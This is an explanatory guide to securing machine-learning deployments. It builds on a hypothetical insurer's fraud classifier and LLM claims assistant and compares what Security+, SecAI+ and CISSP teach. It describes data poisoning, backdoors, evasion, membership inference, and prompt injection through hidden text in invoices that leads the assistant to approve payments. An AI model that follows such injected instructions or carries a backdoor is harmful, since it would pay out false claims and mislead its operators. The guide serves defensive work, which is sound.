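# Securing machine-learning deployments with general cybersecurity training

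## How a machine-learning deployment works and where it can be attacked

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A machine-learning deployment is a trained model in use, together with the data, software, servers and accounts it depends on. The people who secure one may well have a general security certificate, such as CompTIA's Security+ or ISC2's CISSP, but no training in machine learning.

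Some attacks on a deployment, such as stealing a password or breaking into a server with outdated software, would work against any computer system. Others work through the model's data and inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. An attacker can combine the two kinds, for example by breaking into a storage server by ordinary means to change the data that a model will later learn from.

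### An insurer with two models

A hypothetical insurer runs two models. One is a fraud classifier that the insurer trained on its own records. It receives the details of a claim and labels the claim suspicious or ordinary.

The other is a claims assistant, which reads letters and invoices, answers customers and settles small claims. It runs on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The insurer downloaded a model with 70 billion parameters, or model weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The insurer then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset of 50,000 past claims. When the assistant answers, it looks up documents in a retrieval store, which holds 200,000 policy wordings, price lists and letters. The assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and can approve payments of up to $500 on its own.

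Even with the limit, the insurer would lose $50,000 a day if an attacker found a way to turn one request in a thousand into a false payment of $500.

Real insurers already come close to this. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company's account of its own practice, reports that 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims were fully automated in 2025. In this kind of processing, customers upload documents such as invoices, software extracts the text, models compare fields such as the policy number with the policy data, and uncertain cases go to staff. An AI agent is a language-model system that can act through tools such as email, code or payments. In Australia, Allianz uses seven agents for claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. One checks coverage, another looks for fraud and another works out the amount, but according to Allianz's *When the storm clears,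 so should the claim queue*, a person makes every payment decision. The invented insurer has removed that human decision, which makes its assistant harder to secure.

### From raw data to a payment

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data through training and testing to serving the model. An attacker can target any of these steps.

A deployment starts with data collection. The insurer gathers past claims, adjusters' notes and payment records from its own databases. The developer of the downloaded model gathered far more text, probably from a wide range of public websites, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as common practice for models of this type. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can attempt data poisoning, which means planting or altering data so that a model learns or repeats what the attacker wants. That includes the insurer's customers,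 who wrote a good part of its internal records.

Staff then clean and label the data. They remove duplicates, correct dates, and delete personal details that the model does not need. For the fraud classifier, each label records whether an investigator found a past claim fraudulent or honest. The labels need as much protection as the claims do, because a clerk who changes "fraudulent" to "honest" on enough old claims trains the classifier to label similar claims honest.

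In training, an algorithm runs through the examples, compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce a numerical measure of the error. After many rounds, the weights reflect whatever patterns reduced the error, including accidental ones and any an attacker planted. The claims assistant was trained at least twice, first at its developer on a huge body of text, and then at the insurer on the 50,000 claims. Vassilev and colleagues point out that several organisations often divide up data collection, training and application building, more so for generative models than for classifiers. The insurer is therefore responsible for how a model behaves even though it has probably never seen the original training data.

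Next, the team tests the model on examples kept out of training and counts the errors. This catches ordinary mistakes reasonably well, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, because the test examples are unlikely to contain the trigger unless someone already suspects it. One round of testing is also not enough. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with partner agencies in four countries, calls for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model.

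The team then stores the weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per number, the 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware, without the insurer's limits or logs. The original model is public, so a thief gains only what fine-tuning added, but that part came from customers' claims. Someone who can overwrite the weights file can replace the model with another.

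Serving means loading the weights onto a server and answering requests, usually through an interface that other programs call. The insurer's 100,000 requests a day average a little more than one a second. The server and its interface have the same weaknesses as any other web service. Someone who can only send queries may also attack the model without breaking in, by attempting evasion (changing an input so that a model misclassifies it) or model extraction (copying a model's behaviour or parameters by sending it many queries).

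The claims assistant adds two steps before it answers. A search program picks relevant passages from the 200,000 documents, then pastes them into the model's input alongside the insurer's standing instructions and the customer's message. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. That lack makes prompt injection possible, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads. Changes to the retrieved documents also take effect faster than changes to training data, because the model does not need retraining. A false price list affects the next answer that draws on it.

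In the last step, the assistant acts through tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example a claim number and an amount, and a program around the model passes it to the payment system. The payment system's reply goes back into the model's input, and the model continues from there. An attacker who takes control of the assistant's output can therefore move money, whereas without tools they could only produce wrong or embarrassing answers and perhaps leak a document.

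### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners classify harm by the property an attack breaks. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without authorisation. Availability means that authorised users can access it when they need it. Vassilev and colleagues use the same scheme for attacks on models, but call confidentiality "privacy".

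Membership inference is an attack on confidentiality. The attacker queries a model and works out from its answers whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often give more confident answers on examples they were trained on, and that difference can be enough to reveal that a record was included. At the insurer, a successful attack could reveal that a certain person once made a certain claim. Encryption does not prevent this attack because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a model's answers can leak the training data even if the developer kept it secret throughout training.

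Evasion violates a model's integrity. Suppose a claimant discovers that the fraud classifier is sensitive to round sums and late filing. The claimant asks for $1,187.40 instead of $1,200, files within two days, and gets the label "ordinary". Nobody has altered a stored file or misused an account, so a check of the insurer's data would find nothing wrong. The taxonomy still counts this as an integrity violation because the attacker has forced the model to perform against its purpose. Data integrity is narrower and means only that data has not been altered without authorisation. Someone who knows only that meaning may look for the fault in the wrong place.

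Among attacks on availability, the taxonomy describes energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to send queries. The attacker crafts inputs that make the model do far more computation than usual, so that other users wait or get no answer. Unlike a conventional flood of traffic, a small number of these queries may not stand out in request counts, so an insurer that limits only how many requests each customer sends could miss them.

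Generative models add a kind of harm that fits none of these properties well. Vassilev and colleagues call it misuse enablement, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. For example, someone could persuade the claims assistant to write a convincing fake invoice without stealing data or interrupting the service.

### Hashes, signatures and permissions

A handful of general security ideas recur at every step of the pipeline.

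A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit code whatever the size of the file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The insurer can therefore hash its 50,000 claims today and again before training, and if the codes match, the two versions are identical. A match does not show that the claims were sound to begin with, because the codes will also match if the poisoning happened before the first hash.

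A hash also does not show who produced a file, and an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash will go unnoticed. A digital signature deals with this. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this signer approved exactly this file. NSA recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who later changes it sign the revision. The signatures form part of the data's provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. A harmful dataset can still have a valid signature, but the insurer can use the signature to identify who approved the data and ask them about it.

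Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation determines what that person may do. A claims handler authenticates with a password and a code from her phone. The system then authorises her to open only the claims in her own region. Programs also need both checks, including the program that carries payment requests from the assistant.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. The claims assistant needs to read policies and request a payment to the account on file, but it does not need to change the account number. Language models complicate the principle because the text they read can steer them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of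 that party. Read strictly, this rules out the insurer's design, because the assistant approves payments after reading what claimants wrote, and claimants may not approve their own claims.

Defence in depth means using several controls (measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack) so that if one fails, others can still stop the attack or reduce the harm. The insurer could enforce the $500 limit in the payment system, so that it applies regardless of the model's output, and add a program that halts payments when the day's total looks abnormal. A member of staff could review a sample of approvals each week. The controls need to be able to fail independently. Two filters that run on the same language model might not, because the same attack may get past both.

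### Faults that no code change will fix

Suppose the insurer's website lets a customer read someone else's claim by changing a number in the address bar. A developer can fix this by adding the missing authorisation check. Now suppose the fraud classifier passes nearly every claim that comes with an invoice from one particular garage. The code that runs the classifier is correct. The classifier learned this behaviour from its data, and the behaviour is spread across a great many of its weights. According to NSA, a model derives its decision rules from its data, so anyone who can tamper with the data can change the rules.

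SQL injection is a well-known website flaw with a thorough conventional fix. It occurs when a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so that a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats it as a command. According to David C, such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, because a language model does not distinguish internally between instructions and data and only predicts the next fragment of text.

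When bad training data causes a fault, removing the bad records and retraining the model is expensive and may not work. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) considers the common situation in which the owner has found only some of the poisoned records. Retraining from scratch then fails because the remaining records put the trigger back into the new model. The paper instead proposes a form of machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of chosen records. This method reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

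*MUBox* (2025) reports tests of several unlearning methods on a small image classifier trained with some labels deliberately flipped. One method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of poisoned items rose from 2,500 to 5,000, even though the test assumed that the owner had already identified them. Results on such a small model are also weak evidence of how these methods would perform on a language model with 70 billion parameters.

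Flaws in conventional software are generally much easier to fix than flaws in models. Small code changes often fix conventional flaws, although *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that some long-lived ones cannot be patched. For more than a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool classifiers, with little progress on resisting them. Vassilev and colleagues add that most defences for models rest on experiments, without the mathematical guarantees that modern cryptography can often offer, so a new attack may defeat them.

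Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that faults in models are also harder to find and diagnose, because a model's behaviour is opaque and depends heavily on context. The text is a preliminary draft, and NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the comments on it as still under review.

Vendors differ in how they handle such a fault when an outsider reports one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies for receiving reports of security flaws, found that 82% had no policy specific to AI. The study takes this as a sign that most vendors think their existing policies are sufficient, though some may not have considered the matter. Other vendors direct AI reports to a separate address, and the study suggests, as a deliberate simplification,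 that software engineers receive the conventional reports and data scientists receive the AI ones. At the insurer, a report that the assistant paid a false claim could belong to either group, because the cause might be a missing check in the payment program, a planted document in the retrieval store or something the model learned from old claims, and the report probably won't identify which.

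## What security certificates test

Anyone investigating a false payment at the insurer has to check ordinary software as well as the model and its data. A general security certificate covers part of this work. How much it covers depends on which exam the holder took and when, because certifying bodies have only recently begun to add AI to their exams.

CompTIA, a US body that certifies IT skills, runs Security+, an exam for people with about two years of experience. CompTIA says more than 700,000 people had earned the certificate when the 2023 version came out. In 2026 it added SecAI+, a certificate in AI security. ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, runs CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional), a certificate for more senior staff.

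### How CompTIA builds an exam

Certifying bodies publish exam objectives, which are numbered statements of what a candidate must be able to do. For SY0-701, the November 2023 version of Security+, CompTIA (2023) sorts 28 objectives into five domains, each with a fixed share of the exam. Under objective 4.6, for example, candidates must implement and maintain identity and access management in a given scenario. Its listed topics include single sign-on, least privilege and password managers.

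The objectives start from a job task analysis. According to CompTIA's *What Are Exam Objectives?*, a large committee of IT practitioners and their managers identifies the skills the job requires and drafts a standard from them. CompTIA then publishes the draft, and outsiders can report errors or outdated technologies through a form. CompTIA may post several corrected versions before the final one. An exam built this way follows established practice, so the committee is unlikely to give much weight to an attack that few practitioners have met at work.

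CompTIA warns that the topics listed under an exam objective are only examples and that other material may appear. It also changes questions while an exam is in use. Courses and candidates will probably spend little time on unlisted topics, but the exam could still include questions on them.

Security+ has multiple-choice questions and hands-on, performance-based questions, which according to CompTIA assess whether the candidate can deal with real-world situations. The SY0-701 exam has at most 90 questions in total and lasts 90 minutes. The passing score is 750 on a scale from 100 to 900, which is not a percentage of correct answers. Since there is one score for the whole exam, a candidate can do badly on one topic and make up for it on others.

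The verb at the start of an objective determines how much a candidate must be able to do. If the objective is to "summarize" prompt injection at the insurer, candidates might read about an invoice whose hidden text makes the assistant approve a payment, and have to name the attack. If the verb is "implement", they might get a diagram of the assistant with its accounts and tools, and have to remove the permissions that let the hidden text do damage. Someone could name the attack after briefly studying a glossary, but to remove the right permissions they would have to know which ones the assistant needs for its work.

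Objectives that call for practical work usually begin with "given a scenario". Seven of the 28 objectives in SY0-701 begin this way. The rest require candidates to explain, compare or summarise.

### AI in three versions of Security+

Security+ included AI before the current interest in language models. The SY0-601 exam, which opened in 2020, listed tainted training data for machine learning and the security of machine-learning algorithms as examples under adversarial AI. Both came under an objective on identifying the type of an attack from its signs in a given scenario. That is a fairly demanding task, but these were two entries in a long list that also covered malware, passwords and card skimming. The exam had the same maximum of 90 questions (CompTIA, 2023), so a candidate may well have seen no question on AI.

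CompTIA dropped AI from the SY0-701 exam. The exam opened on 7 November 2023, according to CompTIA's *Security+*, with no objective on AI and no AI topic among the examples. CompTIA's flyer *Exam Objectives Comparison* pairs each SY0-701 objective with its nearest equivalent in SY0-601.

The largest domain of SY0-701 is security operations, at 28% of the exam. Threats, vulnerabilities and mitigations make up 22%, and security programme management, which includes risk and suppliers, makes up 20%. Security architecture accounts for 18% and general concepts for 12%. Much of this applies unchanged to the insurer's models. Candidates have to explain hashing and digital signatures, and the exam also covers file integrity monitoring, in which a program recomputes the hashes of important files and raises an alarm if one has changed. The 140-gigabyte weights file is an obvious one to monitor this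 way.

SY0-801 brought AI back to the Security+ exam. It opened on 17 November 2026, according to Training Camp's *CompTIA Security+ SY0-801 Release Date and What We Know*. Training Camp sells courses for the exam, but its account of the final objectives, version 2.0, matches draft 1.4 from CompTIA (2025) on the domain weights, the total of 27 objectives and the AI topics. Security operations now makes up 27% of the exam, threats 24%, architecture 19%, general concepts 16% and programme management 14%. The format and passing score are unchanged from SY0-701.

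The new objective, 2.6, is to "summarize" threats and vulnerabilities that come with the use of AI. It has thirteen example topics. Poisoning, evasion, prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) are attacks. Others, such as bias and hallucinations (fluent but false statements), are faults that need no attacker. The list also includes ethical considerations. Training Camp places "summarize" at the lower end of CompTIA's difficulty scale and expects questions that test whether candidates can recognise and describe the risks, not design defences.

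CompTIA does not publish weights for individual objectives, but its domain weights allow a rough estimate. The threats domain has six objectives and makes up 24% of an exam with at most 90 questions, or at most about 22 questions. If CompTIA spread these evenly, objective 2.6 would get three or four, and a candidate could get all of them wrong and still pass.

Three other objectives also mention AI. Objective 2.4 now includes large language models among its attack surfaces, and 2.5 includes deepfakes among the signs of social engineering. Objective 4.6 requires candidates to apply automation to security work in a given scenario, using tools that include chatbots and agentic AI. The exam therefore requires more skill in using AI than in protecting it. A candidate might have to choose an agent for sorting security alerts, but objective 2.6 doesn't mention agents or what they should be allowed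 to do.

Some of the other changes help a machine-learning team. Draft 1.4 adds public repositories and public object storage to the attack surfaces, which is relevant to the insurer because it downloaded its language model from a public source. The draft also raises vulnerability management from "explain" to "perform tasks" and includes rate limits on requests among the controls candidates must apply. However, it lowers incident response from "explain" to "summarize" and drops file integrity monitoring from the list of controls, although the integrity of files and logs still appears under investigations. CompTIA may have changed details like these in the final version. Training Camp warns that some study guides written from early drafts describe cloud topics that are not in the final version.

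Containerisation is a more awkward loss. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on any server, and teams commonly use containers to serve models. Candidates for SY0-701 had to compare the security of several architectures, including containerisation. Draft 1.4 of the SY0-801 objectives omits it, and Training Camp reports that the final version does too. The objectives still cover related topics such as virtualisation, microservices and sandboxing, so a good candidate will cope. But a new Security+ holder could recognise a prompt injection against the claims assistant without having studied containers like the one it runs in.

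Programme management also lost six percentage points, the biggest shift between the two versions. This domain includes the objective on assessing suppliers, which matters to any organisation that uses a model trained by someone else. If questions are again assumed to be spread evenly, the number on that objective falls from about three to about two.

According to Training Camp, the older exam, SY0-701, can be taken until 11 June 2027 in English and until 13 August 2027 in Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. SY0-801 is so far available only in English. A certificate is valid for three years from the test date, so someone who passes SY0-701 in Spanish in August 2027 can hold a valid Security+ until August 2030 without having answered a question on AI. Holders can also renew through continuing education instead of a new exam, so a current certificate may be based on a much older version.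 All versions appear on a CV simply as Security+. An employer who wants to know which objectives a candidate studied has to ask for the exam code, because even the test date does not identify the version while both exams are offered.

### SecAI+

CompTIA's separate AI certificate goes into far more detail. CompTIA's *SecAI+* gives a launch date of 17 February 2026, a maximum of 60 questions in 60 minutes, and a passing score of 600 on a scale from 100 to 900. Scaled scores cannot be compared between exams, so the lower passing score does not show that this exam is easier. CompTIA recommends three to four years in IT, including at least two in hands-on security, and a certificate such as Security+ beforehand.

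CompTIA (2025) divides the SecAI+ objectives into four domains: securing AI systems (40%), using AI in security work (24%), governance, risk and compliance (19%), and basic AI concepts (17%). If the exam has the maximum of 60 questions, about 24 concern securing AI systems, compared with three or four in SY0-801. Another 14 or so are about using AI tools to find weaknesses, write scripts or handle tickets. These skills are useful but do not protect the insurer's two models.

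The SecAI+ objectives also use stronger verbs. Eight of the 15 open with a scenario or a set of requirements, including all six in the domain on securing AI systems. In that domain, candidates use threat-modelling resources for AI, then implement security controls, access controls, data protection and monitoring. In the sixth objective, they analyse the evidence of an attack and suggest compensating controls, which make up for a weakness that cannot be removed directly.

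Several of these would directly help the insurer. SecAI+ covers limits on input size and on the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), which help against energy-latency attacks. It also covers monitoring the cost of prompts and responses. Its coverage of access control includes agents as well as models, data and interfaces. The attacks it covers include excessive agency, which means that a system can do more through its tools than its task requires. For example, an assistant that needs only to request payments might also be able to change a customer's account number.

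The sixth objective lists 21 kinds of attack, from prompt injection and poisoning to model theft and membership inference. If CompTIA divides the domain evenly among its objectives, about four questions cover all 21, so two people who passed may have answered questions on different attacks. The eight compensating controls include least privilege and rate limits, which work whatever the model does, but also prompt templates and prompt firewalls, which are meant to shape or screen what the model reads. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and that doubt applies to templates and firewalls too. A candidate who memorises the list may not notice that the controls differ in strength.

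CompTIA covers training data less rigorously than access or monitoring. Candidates only have to "explain" provenance, data integrity and data lineage (the record of how data changed on its way to the model). CompTIA lists data integrity controls again among the compensating controls but does not specify what they are. A candidate can therefore pass without having hashed a dataset or traced a record back to its source.

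The objectives omit other tasks. They do not cover model signing, which would let the insurer confirm that its weights file is the one its own team approved, or model file formats, some of which can run code when a program loads them. They include poisoning, but not backdoors or how to retrain or repair a poisoned model. They also leave out adversarial training, in which a team trains a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Incidents are mentioned only in objectives about using AI to manage them.

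CompTIA's web page for the exam describes somewhat more than the objectives contain. CompTIA says there that candidates learn to secure AI deployment environments on an organisation's own premises, in the cloud and in a mix of the two, but no objective deals with the servers themselves. The closest topics are encryption and access to networks and interfaces. Containers appear only in a sample list of lab software for people preparing for the exam. The omissions are partly deliberate, because CompTIA expects candidates to already have general security skills. However, it recommends that background without requiring it, and the newest Security+ no longer lists containers.

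### CISSP

CISSP is broader than Security+ and focuses more on designing and managing security. ISC2 requires five years of paid work in at least two of the exam's eight domains, although a degree or an approved certificate can replace one year. The exam is adaptive, so the computer chooses each question based on earlier answers. Candidates have up to three hours to answer 100 to 150 questions and need 700 out of 1,000 points to pass.

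ISC2's exam outline of April 2024 gives the most weight, 16%, to security and risk management. Architecture and engineering, networks, identity and access management, and security operations have 13% each. Assessment and testing has 12%, and asset security and software development security have 10% each. No domain is devoted to AI. The outline lists AI as an example of an emerging technology that awareness training should keep up with and as one of the tools for detecting attacks, but neither entry is about attacks on models.

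A CISSP holder nevertheless knows much that is useful for securing a machine-learning deployment. The outline includes threat modelling, the systematic search for ways to attack a system. It also covers supplier risks, the security of acquired software, and containers, whose weaknesses candidates must assess and mitigate. Someone with this background could diagram the insurer's pipeline and ask at each step who can write to it. They would probably find the open route into the retrieval store, but would be less likely to think of evasion.

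ISC2 has issued guidance that maps AI content across its nine exams, including CISSP, instead of writing a new outline for each. It is also developing a separate certificate in AI security. Mapping is quicker than waiting for the next outline, since ISC2 revises the CISSP outline only about every three years. With this approach, an AI question can appear under a general objective such as risk management, where someone who had read only the outline would not expect it.

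### The tasks set against the objectives

The table shows how the four exams cover the work of securing a machine-learning deployment. "Taught" means candidates must explain, apply or carry out the task. "Named only" means the topic is listed, but candidates need at most summarise it or compare it with others. "Absent" means it does not appear in the published objectives. The SY0-801 column is based on draft 1.4 and Training Camp's account of the final version, and the CISSP column is based on the April 2024 outline without the later guidance.

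| Task | Security+ SY0-701 | Security+ SY0-801 | SecAI+ | CISSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing hardware, software and data | taught | taught | absent | taught |
| Modelling threats specific to AI | absent | named only | taught | absent |
| Hashing and signing files | taught | taught | absent | taught |
| Recording the provenance of training data | absent | absent | taught | absent |
| Recognising data poisoning | absent | named only | taught | absent |
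| Assessing suppliers | taught | taught | named only | taught |
| Checking a model file's signature and format | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Testing a model for backdoors | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Hardening servers | taught | taught | absent | taught |
| Securing containers | named only | absent | absent | taught |
| Controlling accounts and permissions | taught | taught | taught | taught |
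| Recognising evasion | absent | named only | taught | absent |
| Recognising model extraction | absent | absent | taught | absent |
| Training a model to resist evasion | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Recognising prompt injection | absent | named only | taught | absent |
| Limiting what an agent may do | absent | absent | taught | absent |
| Logging prompts and answers | absent | absent | taught | absent |
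| Investigating an attack from logs | taught | taught | taught | taught |
| Restoring systems from backups | taught | taught | absent | taught |
| Removing the effect of poisoned data from a model | absent | absent | absent | absent |

SecAI+ and the general exams overlap very little. Account control and log investigation are the only tasks that all four cover. Security+ SY0-801 and SecAI+ together cover fifteen of the twenty tasks, while CISSP and SecAI+ cover sixteen, the difference being containers. SecAI+ alone covers ten, and its holder may know how to limit an agent's access without having studied how to harden the server the agent runs on. These counts depend on how one divides the work, and they don't show whether a person who passed can do the tasks in practice.

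Certificate holders can sometimes apply what they already know to an "absent" topic. Checking a model file's signature uses the same mathematics as checking any other file's, so a Security+ holder needs to learn only where the developer publishes the signature and which tool verifies it. Limiting an agent's permissions takes more adaptation because text the agent reads can influence its actions.

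Testing for backdoors, training a model to resist evasion and removing the effect of poisoned data differ from general security work because they deal with behaviour that is spread across the model's weights. A security specialist at the insurer could confirm that the downloaded model came from the right developer and that nobody had altered it on the way. To find out whether the developer's own training data had introduced a backdoor, the specialist would need help from someone who knows how to test models, and even that person might miss it.

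## Listing assets, ranking threats and setting requirements

Securing a deployment starts with threat modelling. The steps are the same as for other software, so a CISSP holder will know them. The team lists the assets, draws how data moves between them and marks the points where data arrives from a less trusted source. It then looks for threats at those points, ranks the threats and gives each one an owner.

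### Making the inventory

The insurer's list begins with standard assets such as servers, the claims database, the payment system and staff accounts. The team then adds the weights of both models, the 50,000 claims for fine-tuning, the fraud labels, the test examples, the retrieval store and the assistant's standing instructions. Editing one sentence of those instructions can change every answer the assistant gives, so the inventory should record who may do so.

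In its draft Cyber AI Profile, NIST advises organisations that use AI for cyber defence to list their models, interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with the integrations and permissions of each. The same list suits the insurer. Permissions are easy to leave out, but they matter most when something goes wrong. If the entry for "Claims assistant, version 4" also records that it can read all policies and request payments of up to $500, an investigator can tell what an attacker could do with it.

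The asset list needs more detail about each dataset than a file name and a location. NIST asks organisations to record where the data came from, what agreements and consent cover its use, and how programs transform it in memory during training. Most security staff are unfamiliar with the last item. If the insurer's training program rewrites dates or drops certain claims as it loads them, the model is trained on data that is never saved as a file, and a hash of the stored file does not cover those changes.

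NIST warns that organisations may struggle to identify AI built into other products, especially in systems they bought from someone else. For example, an update to the insurer's email program could add a feature that summarises messages, without anyone at the insurer deciding to deploy a model. The insurer can ask suppliers about such features when contracts come up for renewal.

Staff also use AI tools without approval, a practice often called shadow AI. A claims handler might paste a customer's letter into a public chatbot for a quick summary. An organisation will find some of this use by checking web traffic logs, expense claims, browser extensions and the list of outside applications connected to work accounts. It will find more by asking staff what they use, provided they don't expect punishment for answering. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, one in five of the organisations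 surveyed reported a breach involving shadow AI, and organisations with a lot of it had breach costs about $670,000 higher on average than those with little or none. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, because organisations that lose track of their AI tools may be careless in other ways too.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram has boxes for programs, data stores and people, and arrows for the data moving between them. A trust boundary is a line that an arrow crosses when data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. In the insurer's diagram, arrows cross a boundary when a customer sends a letter, when the team downloads a model, and when past claims enter training.

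NIST proposes giving network data flows its highest priority for securing AI systems. It suggests sorting traffic by whether it comes from people inside the organisation, ordinary automated programs, AI tools, or outside. It also sees value in monitoring connections to model registries and dataset sources, where a supply-chain attack might show up. A network specialist can do this with familiar tools once the team has said which programs contain models.

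Language models require one change to the usual method. Each arrow in the diagram should show who could have written the content, as well as which system sends it. The assistant may read a customer's letter months after it entered the retrieval store, and storing the letter in the insurer's own database does not make it more trustworthy.

The arrow from the assistant to the payment system also crosses a trust boundary, even though both run on the insurer's network. The assistant sends the payment request, but a claimant's text may have determined what the request contains.

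### What the threat lists are good for

Once the diagram is finished, the team asks what could go wrong at each boundary. Several published lists help with this.

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is the most general of these methods. The name stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). A team can apply it to any diagram and quickly find ordinary faults. At the arrow into the payment system, for example, the team would ask under "spoofing" whether another program could send requests in the assistant's name. However, evasion doesn't fit well into any of the six categories.

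NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (Vassilev et al., 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the model's life, and what the attacker knows and can control. A team can use it to check for kinds of attack they have missed and to consider what access each one would require. The taxonomy is long and fairly academic, so it is a poor starting point for beginners.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The case studies in ATLAS follow attacks from first reconnaissance to final harm, which makes them useful for planning what to log and designing exercises. Some cases are real incidents and others are demonstrations by researchers, so an entry shows that an attack is possible without showing that it is common.

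OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes lists of ten security risks. The 2025 list for applications built on language models begins with prompt injection and also includes excessive agency and weaknesses in retrieval. It suits developers who have an afternoon to review the claims assistant. For the fraud classifier, the OWASP list for machine learning fits better because it covers input manipulation, data poisoning, membership inference and model theft. It dates from 2023, and OWASP labelled it a draft. The order of each list reflects expert judgement about applications in general, so the insurer should not copy it as its own ranking.

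All these lists go out of date. NIST points out that new jailbreaks and prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI research publications than in other sources of cybersecurity information. Someone at the insurer needs to follow that research, or at least read summaries of it.

### Annual loss, and where the formula breaks down

After listing threats, the team has to decide which to deal with first. Security+ SY0-701 includes a standard formula for this:

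annual loss = loss per event × events per year

Suppose the insurer finds from its records that the assistant made 200 wrongful payments of $500 each last year. The annual loss is $500 × 200 = $100,000. A control that costs $30,000 a year and stops 80% of these payments prevents $80,000 of loss, so the insurer saves $50,000 net. The remaining 40 payments still cost it $20,000.

The same arithmetic gives a break-even point. The control saves an average of $400, which is 80% of $500, for each wrongful payment that would otherwise occur. Dividing its $30,000 cost by $400 gives 75, so the control pays for itself if the insurer would otherwise make more than 75 such payments a year.

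Multiplying the cost of an incident by its yearly frequency works well for ordinary mistakes and familiar fraud, where last year is a reasonable guide to next year, but badly for attacks with no known frequency. Suppose a backdoor in a downloaded model would cost an insurer $2 million. The annual loss is $200,000 if this happens once in ten years, but $2,000 if it happens once in a thousand. Nobody can say which figure is closer, so a manager could justify either buying a $30,000 control or rejecting it by choosing the frequency.

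An attacker can also change the frequency overnight. Once someone finds wording that makes the assistant approve a false claim, they can reuse it or sell it. If one request in a thousand then succeeded, losses would reach $50,000 a day and match last year's total in two days. The 80% figure is similarly unreliable, because the team measured it against past attacks, and attackers who learn about the control will look for a way around it.

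NIST writes in its draft profile that organisations calculate and rank AI risk differently because AI systems are generally less predictable than other software. The profile does not include a replacement formula.

### Which attacks occur in practice

Better incident data would reduce the guesswork, but the existing data is patchy. In 2022, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, argued that research on adversarial machine learning had drifted away from what attackers do. Much of that research assumed attackers who calculate gradients, which show how to change each part of an input to shift the model's answer the most. The paper examined phishing pages that a commercial detector had difficulty classifying and found simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. The paper predates the spread of language-model agents, and prompt injection has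 since made it even easier to attack a model without mathematics.

IBM's 2025 report covers 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. These breaches most often came through compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins. The 13% is only about 78 organisations, and every organisation in the report had already suffered a breach, so the insurer can't use the figure to estimate how likely it is to be attacked.

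Individual cases also involve ordinary methods that someone with a general cybersecurity certificate would recognise. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product, to take data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 341 malicious ones, most of which tricked users into installing conventional malware.

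Attacks on models themselves may be undercounted, because a successful evasion of the fraud classifier looks like an honest claim, whereas a stolen token usually leaves a login record. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which NIST recommends as a source of threat information, rely heavily on cases that someone noticed and reported. They also do not show how many deployments went unharmed, so they cannot provide the number of events per year that the formula requires.

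### Ranking without a frequency

The insurer can instead rank threats by how much damage an attacker could do before being stopped and how much access the attacker would need. Neither requires an estimate of how often attacks occur. Security+ also teaches this kind of qualitative ranking, which uses levels such as high and low rather than dollar amounts.

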